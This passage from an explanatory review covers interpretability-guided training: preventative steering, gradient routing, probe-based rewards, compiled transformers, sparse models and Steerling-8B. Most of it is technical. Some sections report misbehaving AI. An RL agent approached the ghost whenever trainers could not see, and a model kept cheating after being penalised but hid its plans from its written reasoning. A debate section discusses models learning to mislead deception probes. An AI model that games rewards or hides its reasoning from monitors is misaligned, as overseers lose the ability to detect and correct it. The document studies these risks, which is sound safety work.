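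Grant and colleagues measured a reversal of this kind. The gradient pushed activations towards malice without steering and away from it with steering. When they deleted that part of the gradient, the protection weakened but did not disappear, so the reversal is only part of the explanation.

The researchers compared steering with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts include a request for the bad trait and later prompts leave it out. A builder can do this without working with the model's internals. A language model scored the answers for malice from 0 to 100. To test whether the methods also suppressed harmless learning, the researchers trained on a version of the data written entirely in capitals and measured how much the model still picked up the habit of writing that way.

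| | No protection | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice after moderately malicious examples | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Malice after intensely malicious examples | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Text in capitals | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

The researchers set the strength of each method so that both reduced the model's use of capitals by about the same amount. At that setting, the methods protected the model from malice about equally well, and a builder would find the prompt much easier to use. Stronger settings prevented nearly all the malice but also kept the model from writing in capitals.

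Steering was clearly better at removing a trait that a model already had. When the researchers continued training a malicious model on intensely malicious examples, steering left it 61.0 points less malicious than unprotected training did, compared with 0.7 points for inoculation prompting. The effect depended on the steering vector's direction, since with a random vector of the same size, the model kept 98 per cent of the malice it would have learned without protection.

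An outside audit found side effects that the usual checks would miss. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on examples of flattery or of hallucination, which is when a model makes things up. Without steering, the models then showed the trait in 89 to 100 per cent of their evaluation. Steering hardly affected general knowledge, with scores on the MMLU exam varying by at most 2.1 points as the strength changed. It had a much larger effect on how often the models went along with harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test:

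| Model, trained on hallucinations | Hallucination score with strongest steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

A vector for hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data had weakened the models' tendency to refuse, and that steering partly prevented this. With the flattery vector, however, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference this small may be noise. A builder who checked only the target trait and MMLU would have missed even the large differences.

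### Choosing where a model learns

Gradient routing leaves the activations alone and controls which parts of the network learn from which examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on the data. If the mask contains only true and false values, the change to a layer takes about one line of PyTorch:

```python
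h = layer(x)
h = torch.where(mask, h, h.detach())
```

The command `detach()` leaves a number unchanged but stops any gradient from passing back through it. If a layer outputs three numbers and the mask for a text about viruses is (False, True, False), the layer's output doesn't change, but only the second number passes a gradient back. Through this layer, the text therefore updates only the weights that produce that number.

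Cloud and colleagues trained a transformer with 303 million parameters from scratch. In layers 6 to 18, they let gradients from the token "California" pass only through the first number of the residual stream. After training, that number was also associated with related words they had not routed, including Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption. Once a region has learned something useful from the routed data, it also helps with related data, so the rest of the network has less need to learn the same thing.

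Absorption could help builders who want to remove a capability but can't label all the data that teaches it. Cloud and colleagues tested this with a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons, routed the forest stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method reduced the model's ability to predict such stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of the data did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories. When they labelled every forest story, the model had the most trouble relearning the subject if those stories had been left out of the data.

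They also tried the method on a model with 700 million parameters, where they routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the chosen neurons at first damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than those of biology text. After brief retraining, which included two biology examples, the loss remained 0.182 higher on biology and 0.032 higher on web text. The method did separate the two, but the increase on web text is not trivial for a builder. If loss falls with computation as in the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.05$, offsetting that increase would take about 24 per cent more computation.

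The method also worked in a small game. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid was supposed to go to a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the trainers could only sometimes see which one it reached. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid the ghost when the trainers could see the outcome and approach it when they couldn't. Cloud and colleagues routed the two behaviours to separate modules and then used only the diamond module. Their agent did as well with 5 per cent of outcomes visible as the other methods did with 30 per cent.

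Gradient routing doesn't require a sparse autoencoder or a known circuit, because the builder chooses in advance which region of the model should learn a capability. But results depend heavily on which data and region the builder picks, and Cloud and colleagues found it hard to balance removing a capability against damaging the others.

### A probe as a reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes in reinforcement learning to try to reduce hallucinations in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Checking a long answer is expensive because a stronger model has to look up every claim. They did this once, having Gemini 2.5 Pro label claims in Gemma's answers using web search, and then trained probes to predict the labels from Gemma's activations.

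Each round of training works as follows:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be false.
2. If a claim looks false, Gemma has to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the response, and a probe on the copy's activations scores it.
4. That score, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, becomes the reward.

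After 360 steps, the complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Goodfire's home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, attributes the result to using interpretability to guide training. The breakdown in the paper is more modest:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer lead to fewer errors later in it | 35 |
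| Corrections fix or withdraw false claims | 13 |

A builder who ran the trained weights in the usual way would get only the first 10 points. The rest requires running the probes while the model writes and making up to 32 attempts at each correction. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and its own corrections placed in the text, already achieved a reduction of roughly 31 per cent.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether training had caused any damage. The trained model made as many claims as before, about 63 per answer, so its answers had not simply become evasive. Most benchmark scores moved by a point or less, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The reward probe ranked corrections equally well using activations from the trained model or the frozen copy, so training had not ruined the probe.

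The strongest argument for the method is its low price. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for querying Gemini every time. But the main comparisons are with the original Gemma and with partial versions of the same system, so they don't show whether the cheaper reward trains a model as well as Gemini's judgments would. Gemini also judged the final results, using much the same procedure that had produced the labels, though the researchers checked many of these judgments by hand.

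### Learning arithmetic without the pirate speech

Goodfire wants to choose what a model learns from each training example. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Tom McGrath calls this "intentional design". He gives the example of a text in which someone does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time.

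To separate the two lessons, Goodfire compares the gradient in the residual stream with the direction of each SAE feature. For a text of $T$ tokens, the score of feature $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{j,t}\,(d_j \cdot g_t)$$

Here $d_j$ is the feature's direction and $a_{j,t}$ is its activity at token $t$. We take $g_t$ to be the change in the activation that would lower the loss fastest, so a positive score means training would strengthen the feature.

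Suppose that the arithmetic feature has the direction (1, 0), the pirate feature has the direction (0, 1), and the text has two tokens:

| Token | Arithmetic activity | Pirate activity | $g_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arr" | 0 | 2 | (0.1, 0.3) |
| "12" | 3 | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.2) |

Arithmetic scores $(0 \times 0.1 + 3 \times 0.4)/2 = 0.6$, and pirate speech scores $(2 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2)/2 = 0.35$. Training on the text would strengthen both. In Goodfire's real example, the list also included features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So". The features have labels in ordinary language, so McGrath imagines a language model that reads each example's list and decides what to keep, following an instruction such as "stop talking like a pirate".

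McGrath reports that deleting the pirate part of the gradient, which would turn (0.4, 0.2) into (0.4, 0), doesn't work. The texts still contain pirate words, and the model can still lower its loss by predicting them. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explains that deleting one direction at one layer leaves the model able to learn pirate speech in later layers. He calls this kind of deletion fighting backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients.

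Nanda's point about easy routes explains why blocking a concept could work for faulty code but fail for pirate speech. A model can learn to write faulty code without becoming malicious, but it can't predict a pirate's words without learning how pirates talk. Preventative steering avoids this problem by supplying the trait from outside during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it.

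McGrath writes in his essay that there are algorithms that learn the arithmetic and leave out the pirate speech, but he doesn't describe them or give results. In the interview he said that Goodfire was holding some work back for commercial and safety reasons. He concedes that a builder could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as generating arithmetic examples in plain English. He hopes to offer a way to solve it for each example, with no extra data.

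Inspecting the data may be enough, though. In *Thinking in Silico*, a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire co-founder Dan Balsam described predictive data debugging. Researchers run the training examples through a model, look for active features that nobody meant to strengthen, and trace them to the examples responsible. They can then remove those examples or change the reward. The two remedies had roughly the same effect and did roughly the same damage. If that holds more widely, a builder could get much of the benefit by using features to clean the data, without changing the training software.

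### When a feature's meaning changes

An SAE describes the model it was trained on, but further training changes that model. Suppose the pirate direction starts as (0, 1) and turns to (0.8, 0.6) after a few thousand steps. The old feature would activate on pirate text at only 0.6 of the true strength, and also respond to anything else that now lies along (0, 1). Its label would stay the same, so a language model that relied on the label could strengthen or suppress the wrong thing.

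McGrath considers this perhaps the hardest problem for intentional design, because the parts of a model also adapt to one another as they change. He expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, when a model has already formed most of its concepts. The scores depend on those concepts, so they would be of little use near the start of pre-training.

Computing rewards from a frozen copy of the model avoids the problem, since the copy's features never change. Goodfire's hallucination probes also kept working on the trained model, but that training lasted 360 steps and targeted one behaviour. Researchers could instead retrain their tools periodically. This would take engineering work, and Nanda also worries that each new probe would put more pressure on the model to represent things in ways that probes can't read, until eventually no probe might work.

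### What Silico offers

Goodfire released Silico, a platform for designing models, in April 2026. According to its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, Silico can show what drives a model's predictions, check the model's internals for problems such as undertraining, trace failures to their causes, and help builders change the data, the objective or the architecture. AI agents plan and run the experiments. The page gives no measurements of how well any of this works.

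Balsam said in his later interview that an individual subscription costs $1,000 a month, with half off for the first two months, and includes enough credit for five to ten autonomous experiments a week. Subscribers can spend the credit on the agents or on GPU time, and they pay nothing for computing if they connect their own machines. Goodfire also gives grants to some researchers in AI safety and the life sciences.

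The users named in the interview include Prime Intellect, which is automating post-training, and Baseten, which is trying to reduce the memory models need for long texts. The researcher Cameron Berg has used Silico to study whether models can detect when someone has inserted a concept into their activations. One project seems especially relevant to training. After a reinforcement learning run collapsed and the model kept starting its answers with the same token, someone restored variety by editing weights, without repeating the run.

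These examples show that people outside Goodfire use the product, but not that it works better than ordinary debugging. Goodfire's own claims are bolder. Balsam said that a one-day company hackathon produced leading classifiers for biological risk and a leading audio model for its size, and that Goodfire had several times removed half of a model's parameters without losing performance.

The best outside evidence concerns Goodfire's earlier research with the Arc Institute, which interpreted Evo 2, a model of DNA, and found features that match known biological concepts. That work appeared in *Nature*, but it studied a model that had already been trained. The evidence that Goodfire can guide training comes mainly from its own papers. Balsam said that only a small part of the company's research effort goes into steering training, and most goes into analyzing how models work internally.

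### Would training ruin the audit?

Many safety researchers oppose using interpretability to guide training and want to reserve it for evaluation. Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on a monitoring signal "the most forbidden technique". If a laboratory trains a model until a probe no longer detects deception, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may still deceive them without the probe detecting it. Auditors could then no longer use the probe to tell which had happened.

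OpenAI found this kind of failure in written reasoning. When researchers penalised a model for planning to cheat on its tasks, it cheated less at first. The cheating later came back, but the plans no longer appeared in the reasoning.

Nanda replies that all training uses an imperfect measure of what people want. Laboratories already train on behaviour, although this can teach a model to behave well only when someone is checking. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. Whether training on internals is acceptable depends on facts that nobody has established, such as whether researchers could still train a working probe after using a different one in training.

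One critic answered that training on activations differs from training on behaviour because it leaves auditors with nothing further to check. When a laboratory trains on behaviour, auditors can still check the written reasoning, and if that becomes unreliable too, they can check the activations.

Nanda thinks this treats interpretability as a single tool. Linear probes might stop working on a model while more complex probes, or activation oracles, still work. McGrath builds on the same idea, suggesting that tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, be used during training, when every computation adds to the cost. Slower and more thorough tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, would be kept for the audit. He admits that this is hypothetical, and that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so training against one could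 weaken several at once.

McGrath also replies that the method matters more than the general category. He agrees that nobody should compute gradients through a probe, because doing so quickly ruins it. With a frozen copy and a simple reward, hallucinating less seems to have been easier for Gemma than misleading the probe. According to McGrath and Balsam, the research organisation FAR.AI has also found that only some arrangements damage a probe. Balsam later said that Goodfire had made such methods work in models of up to a trillion parameters, but still described the overall results as mixed.

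Even the simple reward is controversial. Nanda considers it less worrying than using a probe in the loss, because the model gets less information about how the probe works. Another participant in the discussion expected the reward to be worse, since a model trained with it might learn habits that mislead many probes instead of one. Nanda pointed out that reward models have long resembled probes, with no obvious harm to interpretability so far.

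They also disagree about who has the burden of proof. The critic thinks laboratories should have to show that a method is safe before using it, but expects them to use any profitable method until someone shows that it hides bad behaviour. Nanda answers that outsiders could easily test for this, though they would also have to show that the damaged tools were worth keeping. Misuse probes are the one use he already considered important, and Balsam says nearly all the leading laboratories now have them, so those laboratories would be worse off if training made probes unreliable.

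The result with Gemma leaves open whether interpretability can guide training against problems that are harder to check than hallucination. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini look up the model's claims, so they would have noticed if the probe had stopped working. Nobody can look up whether a model is being deceptive, so a deception probe could fail without anyone knowing. Goodfire's founders accept this. Balsam advises against using current methods to make a model less deceptive, and McGrath would not yet use them on a leading model for any purpose. He would first want exercises in which auditors search models for hidden problems, to confirm that the auditors do at least as well after a model has had this kind of training as before.

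## Can a model be written as a program, or trained to be readable?

Auditors would have far less to search for in a model if someone had chosen its mechanism in advance. To get such a model, a builder could write a program and convert it into weights without training, or train a network under constraints that keep it simple enough to read. Researchers have done both, mostly at a very small scale.

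### A programming language with a transformer's limits

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Its operations match the parts of a transformer, and it leaves out anything a transformer can't do. For example, it has no loops that run for as long as the input requires, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers.

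A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens of the input and their positions. It can change the value at each position separately, for instance by doubling every number. This corresponds to an MLP layer. Combining information from different positions takes two operations that together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that pass a test. `aggregate` then averages the values at the marked positions. `selector_width` counts the marks.

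Two lines are enough to count how often each token occurs:

```
same_token = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same_token)
```

If the tokens are the letters of "hello", the first line marks, for each letter, every position that holds the same letter. The second line counts the marks and returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

Weiss and colleagues also used a RASP program to guide training. The task was to count, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. They trained a two-layer transformer both to give the right answers and to attend to the positions that the program selects. The transformer reached 99.9 per cent accuracy, and its attention patterns looked like the program's.

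### Compiling the counting program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) went further and removed the training. Tracr is a compiler, a program that translates code from one form into another, and it outputs the weights of a transformer.

The counting program needs a trick, because attention can average but not count. Tracr requires every text to begin with a special start marker. Each position attends equally to the marker and to all $n$ matching tokens, so the marker receives a share $a$ of the attention, and an MLP layer can recover the count from that share:

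$$a = \frac{1}{n+1}, \qquad n = \frac{1}{a} - 1$$

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, in which the tokens feed the comparison and the comparison feeds the count.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take. For texts of up to five letters, no count can exceed 5.
3. It translates each operation into parts of a transformer. Here, the comparison and the count become one attention layer and one MLP layer.
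4. It assigns these parts to layers in an order that respects the graph.
5. It gives each variable its own place in the residual stream, which no other variable may use. The letter "l" might be the list (0, 0, 1, 0), with one slot each for "h", "e", "l" and "o".
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

In the attention layer, the score for two letters $x_i$ and $x_j$ is $x_i^{\top} W x_j$. Suppose that $W$ has 20 along its diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Two identical letters then score 20 and two different letters score 0. Suppose also that the start marker always scores 20. Softmax gives a score of 20 about 485 million times the weight of a score of 0, so the other letters receive practically nothing:

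| Current letter | Start marker | h | e | l | l | o | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| e | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| l (either one) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 |
| o | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The finished network counts correctly the first time it runs, and a person can explain every weight's value. It is also wasteful. In one of the paper's examples, the compiled model calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its residual stream has 14 numbers per token, 12 of which only hold the input, and two of its four layers do nothing.

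### What compiled models are good for

Compiled models are mainly useful for testing interpretability methods, because researchers know exactly what these models compute and can check a method's findings against that. A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 has no known program to compare it with. Lindner and colleagues note that Conmy and others have since used Tracr to check a method that finds circuits automatically. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections made for such tests, one with 121 RASP programs and another with 86.

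The tests are easier than the real task because compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Each variable has its own dimensions, and the models often have more layers than they need. Researchers have therefore converted some compiled models into versions with more realistic weights. Lindner and colleagues treat success on a compiled model as a minimum standard. This seems right, since a method that can't find such a neatly laid out mechanism is unlikely to find one in GPT-2. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method will work on trained models.

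Training can change a mechanism that someone has deliberately specified. This happened when the researchers tried to make their compiled models more compact. They froze the compiled weights and trained only one matrix, which squeezed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The model that looks for "x" worked as well with 6 numbers per token as with 14. A model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs. The compiled version had stored each number's new position as a list with one slot per position, and the squeezed version apparently stored it as a single number.

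### Why nobody writes a language model this way

Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, because nobody can write one in any programming language. A rule for counting letters fits in two lines, but no one knows the rules for continuing an arbitrary email, poem or legal contract, which is why people train networks to do it. Lindner and colleagues likewise thought Tracr would probably never produce a full language model.

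According to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), RASP and Tracr assume that MLP layers have bias terms, that each position has a fixed code, and that nothing rescales the residual stream. Many recent models break all three assumptions.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, made compiled programs more practical without removing the basic limit. ALTA is a language and compiler that can express loops by using the same weights in every layer. One program checks whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. At each layer, the next token combines its own value with the result from its left-hand neighbour. For the input 1, 0, 1, the running results after two layers are 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 means "even". A longer sequence needs more passes but no new weights.

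ALTA also stores MLP computations as a short list of rules, whereas Tracr uses a table of every possible combination of values. Suppose a program must check whether five letters spell one of 1,000 listed words. A full table needs $26^5$ (nearly 12 million) entries, while a list needs one rule per word. However, ALTA handles only programs that give a definite answer, so it can't represent the probabilities of different outcomes that a language model has to produce for every token.

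Shaw and colleagues were more interested in why training so often fails to find an algorithm that a transformer could run. They trained networks on every intermediate value from an ALTA program, as well as the final answers. Sometimes this was enough for the network to learn the algorithm, and sometimes it failed because of a limitation in the architecture, such as how the network encoded positions. They also proved that if part of a program makes no difference to the training examples, those examples don't determine all of the weights. For instance, a network can't learn to carry from additions in which no digit ever carries. A builder could use that result without compiling anything, although most would already know to include sums with carrying. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) has since adapted the ALTA compiler to support mathematical proofs about transformers.

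### Training a network that converts into code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen reversed the order in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). They first trained a modified transformer, which software can then convert into a readable Python program, according to *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of AI and compilers. Nobody has to know the algorithm in advance, but the architecture is much stricter. Its variables take discrete values, and a head can't spread its attention over many tokens in varying amounts. The survey finds that research on translating between programs and weights is still limited in program size and range of operations.

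In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) dropped those restrictions and tried to extract programs from small transformers they had trained in the normal way. Their method first rewrites the whole network in a version of RASP, with a variable for every path information can take through the layers. It then removes whatever doesn't affect the output and replaces complicated operations with simple ones where it can. They counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

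One of the networks had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. The first program written from this four-layer model had 16,201,616 lines, and pruning reduced it to three. The short program averages all the tokens, which gives the share of each character, and outputs the character with the largest share. Another network had learned to copy strings, and its program was the two-step mechanism of an induction head.

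The method worked well only on networks that had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On ordinary algorithmic tasks, they could extract programs from the networks that handled the longer inputs but not from the others. On tasks that involved recognising artificial languages, the method worked on nine of the 14 networks that handled longer inputs and on none of the three that didn't.

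A builder can test a network on longer inputs without extracting a program, but the program also explains how the network handles inputs of any length, whereas a circuit usually describes one kind of prompt. These networks had at most four layers, though, and each had learned one task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, but some of its individual skills might.

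### When AI systems write the weights

Since November 2026, language models have sometimes written or edited a network's weights directly, after a user describes in ordinary language what the network should do. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) traces the term "weight-space programming" to a blog post of 2 November from MIT's computer science laboratory. In one of the laboratory's examples, GPT-6 Astra repaired a failing controller for a simulated car by changing 3.5 per cent of the controller's weights in a single reply. It also wrote networks that played games better than ones trained for 100 million steps. The tractor project used the same approach to steer a real tractor.

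Using language models to write weights removes most of the labour but not the need for a rule. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) finds that the language models seem to design a strategy first and then translate it into on/off switches. One network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Every language model scored higher when it wrote its strategy as ordinary code.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion with unpublished games. The written networks handled new levels better than networks trained on a few sample levels, because the language models had been given the rules of the game. But a single update from a standard reinforcement learning method eliminated most of a written network's success. This is a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to write a first version by hand and refine it through training.

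Others are compiling programs into part of a language model and leaving the rest unchanged. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists several such projects, including a file system and a processor inside the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The paper's own system puts a small trained network into layers added to a larger model, and the small network's output appears in the text as ordinary tokens. Compiling only part of a model avoids the need to write a program for language. But there is a simpler alternative, since language models can already call a calculator or run Python.

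### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a looser constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They limited how many connections a network could have and left the use of those connections to be learned in training. Letting each neuron read from only a few places pushes training toward keeping each concept in one place.

They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In a matrix with a million weights and a target of one in 1,000, only 1,000 would stay nonzero. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. The network began with all its connections and lost most of them gradually, usually over the first half of training. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero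 at many points in the network.

They then tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it with everything else held at its average activation. When sparse and ordinary models had the same pre-training loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

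The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines which closing mark the model writes. Deleting a circuit's few nodes from the full network badly damaged the network's performance on the task, so the network was using them.

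Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a nested list with too few brackets if the list was long enough. They were right, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Stephen Casper had asked for this kind of prediction.

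A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models individually had an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Much of the problem is that GPUs are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block don't save them any work. Training also leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

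If the same ratio held for Olmo 3's $2.75 million reasoning model, a sparse equivalent would cost between $275 million and $2.75 billion. Gao and colleagues say sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models.

When the researchers made a model wider but kept the same number of non-zero weights, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. But they couldn't get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing readability. Even at that size, the circuits for harder tasks had concepts spread across several nodes. The researchers studied three circuits by hand, and each took about a day.

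Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to explain ordinary dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. To save computation, they propose training a bridged model on one important subject, such as deception or refusals, rather than on everything the dense model can do.

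### Steerling's named concepts

The start-up Guide Labs built the largest concept-bottleneck language model, which has 8 billion parameters. It announced the model in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) and published the technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June.

The company first built a system to produce labels. The system extracted descriptions from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a classifier to tag over a trillion tokens with those concepts. Steerling learned to predict these tags while it learned to fill in missing words.

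Most of Steerling is a normal transformer. The difference comes after the last layer, where a concept module splits the final activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a sum of directions for named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a sum of directions that the model found for itself and nobody has named, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The last step of a language model is a simple multiplication, so the score of each possible token $y$ splits in the same way:

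$$\text{score}(y) = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Suppose the named concepts add 1.0 to the score for "beach", the unnamed ones add 1.1, and the remainder adds 0.3. A user can see exactly how much of the score came from "travel" or "summer", and can remove a concept by subtracting its contribution.

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6 per cent of Steerling's predictions by this kind of sum, which counts named and unnamed concepts together. In the "beach" example, the figure would be 2.1 out of 2.4, or 87.5 per cent, although named concepts contributed less than half of the score. The finished model can use up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones for each prediction, so the reported figure is a poor measure of how far people can follow its reasoning.

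The sum is also exact by definition, because $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave over, so it would be exact even if the concepts were nonsense. Guide Labs discourages the model from relying on the remainder by randomly deleting parts of it during training. It also asked human readers to rate how well the labels fitted the words typical of each concept. They gave the automatic labels 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people. That is good evidence about the labels, but it doesn't test what the model does with them.

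A forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, raised this objection soon after the release. The post's concern was that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no real effect on its decisions. Guide Labs has a partial answer, since each concept's direction does feed into the output. But the company found that a highly active concept didn't always make the model write about it, because the concept's direction could also favour unrelated words. It added training on responding to inserted concepts, and steering then improved with almost no change in benchmark scores.

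### How good is Steerling?

Guide Labs compared Steerling with other base models of about the same size, using their average score on seven tests. These include MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
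| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and Steerling's average is about a tenth below theirs, which is a respectable result for a small company. But Steerling's lead over Llama 2, a model from 2023, comes entirely from the math test GSM8K, and Guide Labs had added mathematics to the later training data. Without that test, Llama 2 leads 54.0 to 52.9. These comparisons can't show how much the concept module lowers performance, because the models also differ in their data and training methods.

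Guide Labs ran a fairer test on smaller models, training the same designs with and without the module. It concluded that the module has a small, fixed effect on how loss falls with computation, and that the penalty doesn't grow with model size. The smallest models make this hard to judge, because the module makes up 89 per cent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 per cent in Steerling. The largest of these runs used about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Steerling used roughly 250 times as many, and its loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 predicted from the smaller runs.

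The company also says that its models become more interpretable as they grow. It bases this on four measures, and training directly rewards improvement on three of them, so one would expect some progress with scale.

### Does hand-made structure lose to scale?

| Approach | What the designer fixes | Largest scale reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASP with Tracr or ALTA | Every weight | Algorithms such as sorting and addition | Cannot produce open-ended text |
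| Weight-space programming | Every weight, through a description | Small controllers and game players | Lower game scores than ordinary code |
| Learning Transformer Programs | The form of variables and attention | Small models that convert to Python | Few kinds of operation |
| Weight-sparse transformers | The number of connections | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
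| Steerling-8B | A list of concepts just before the output | 8 billion parameters | About a tenth below rivals that used more computation |

The table supports Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" about scale. The more of the mechanism a designer fixes, the smaller the model has stayed. Better engineering might reduce the computation that sparse training needs, but a hundredfold disadvantage is hard to overcome when competing methods are also improving. Hand-written programs face a more basic obstacle, because more computation doesn't help anyone work out what to write.

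But designers routinely impose structure on large models, such as attention and the gates that Qwen added to it. Both have stayed in use because they help the network learn while leaving it free to learn almost anything. So a partial constraint can scale, and Steerling is some evidence that a list of concepts may be one such constraint. Gradient routing is also a partial constraint, since it fixes where a network learns something but not how.

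A constraint loose enough to be practical may explain very little about the model. Steerling's concepts enter only after the transformer has finished its computation. If the model gets a long addition wrong, the list of concepts may show that "arithmetic" was active, but it can't show where a digit failed to carry. A researcher could explain that error completely in a model compiled with Tracr, and perhaps in a sparse model.

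A builder might accept this if the list is enough to answer the questions that matter, such as which topics influenced a loan decision. When a builder needs the details of a computation, the more promising reply to Sutton is to apply strict constraints to a small part of the problem, as in a bridged sparse model of refusals or a compiled calculator inside a larger network. Neither has yet produced a better result for a builder than the usual tools. The missing evidence for Steerling's kind of constraint is a comparison of two large models trained on the same data with the same budget, one with the concept module and one without.

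## What is given up to make interpretability easy to use?

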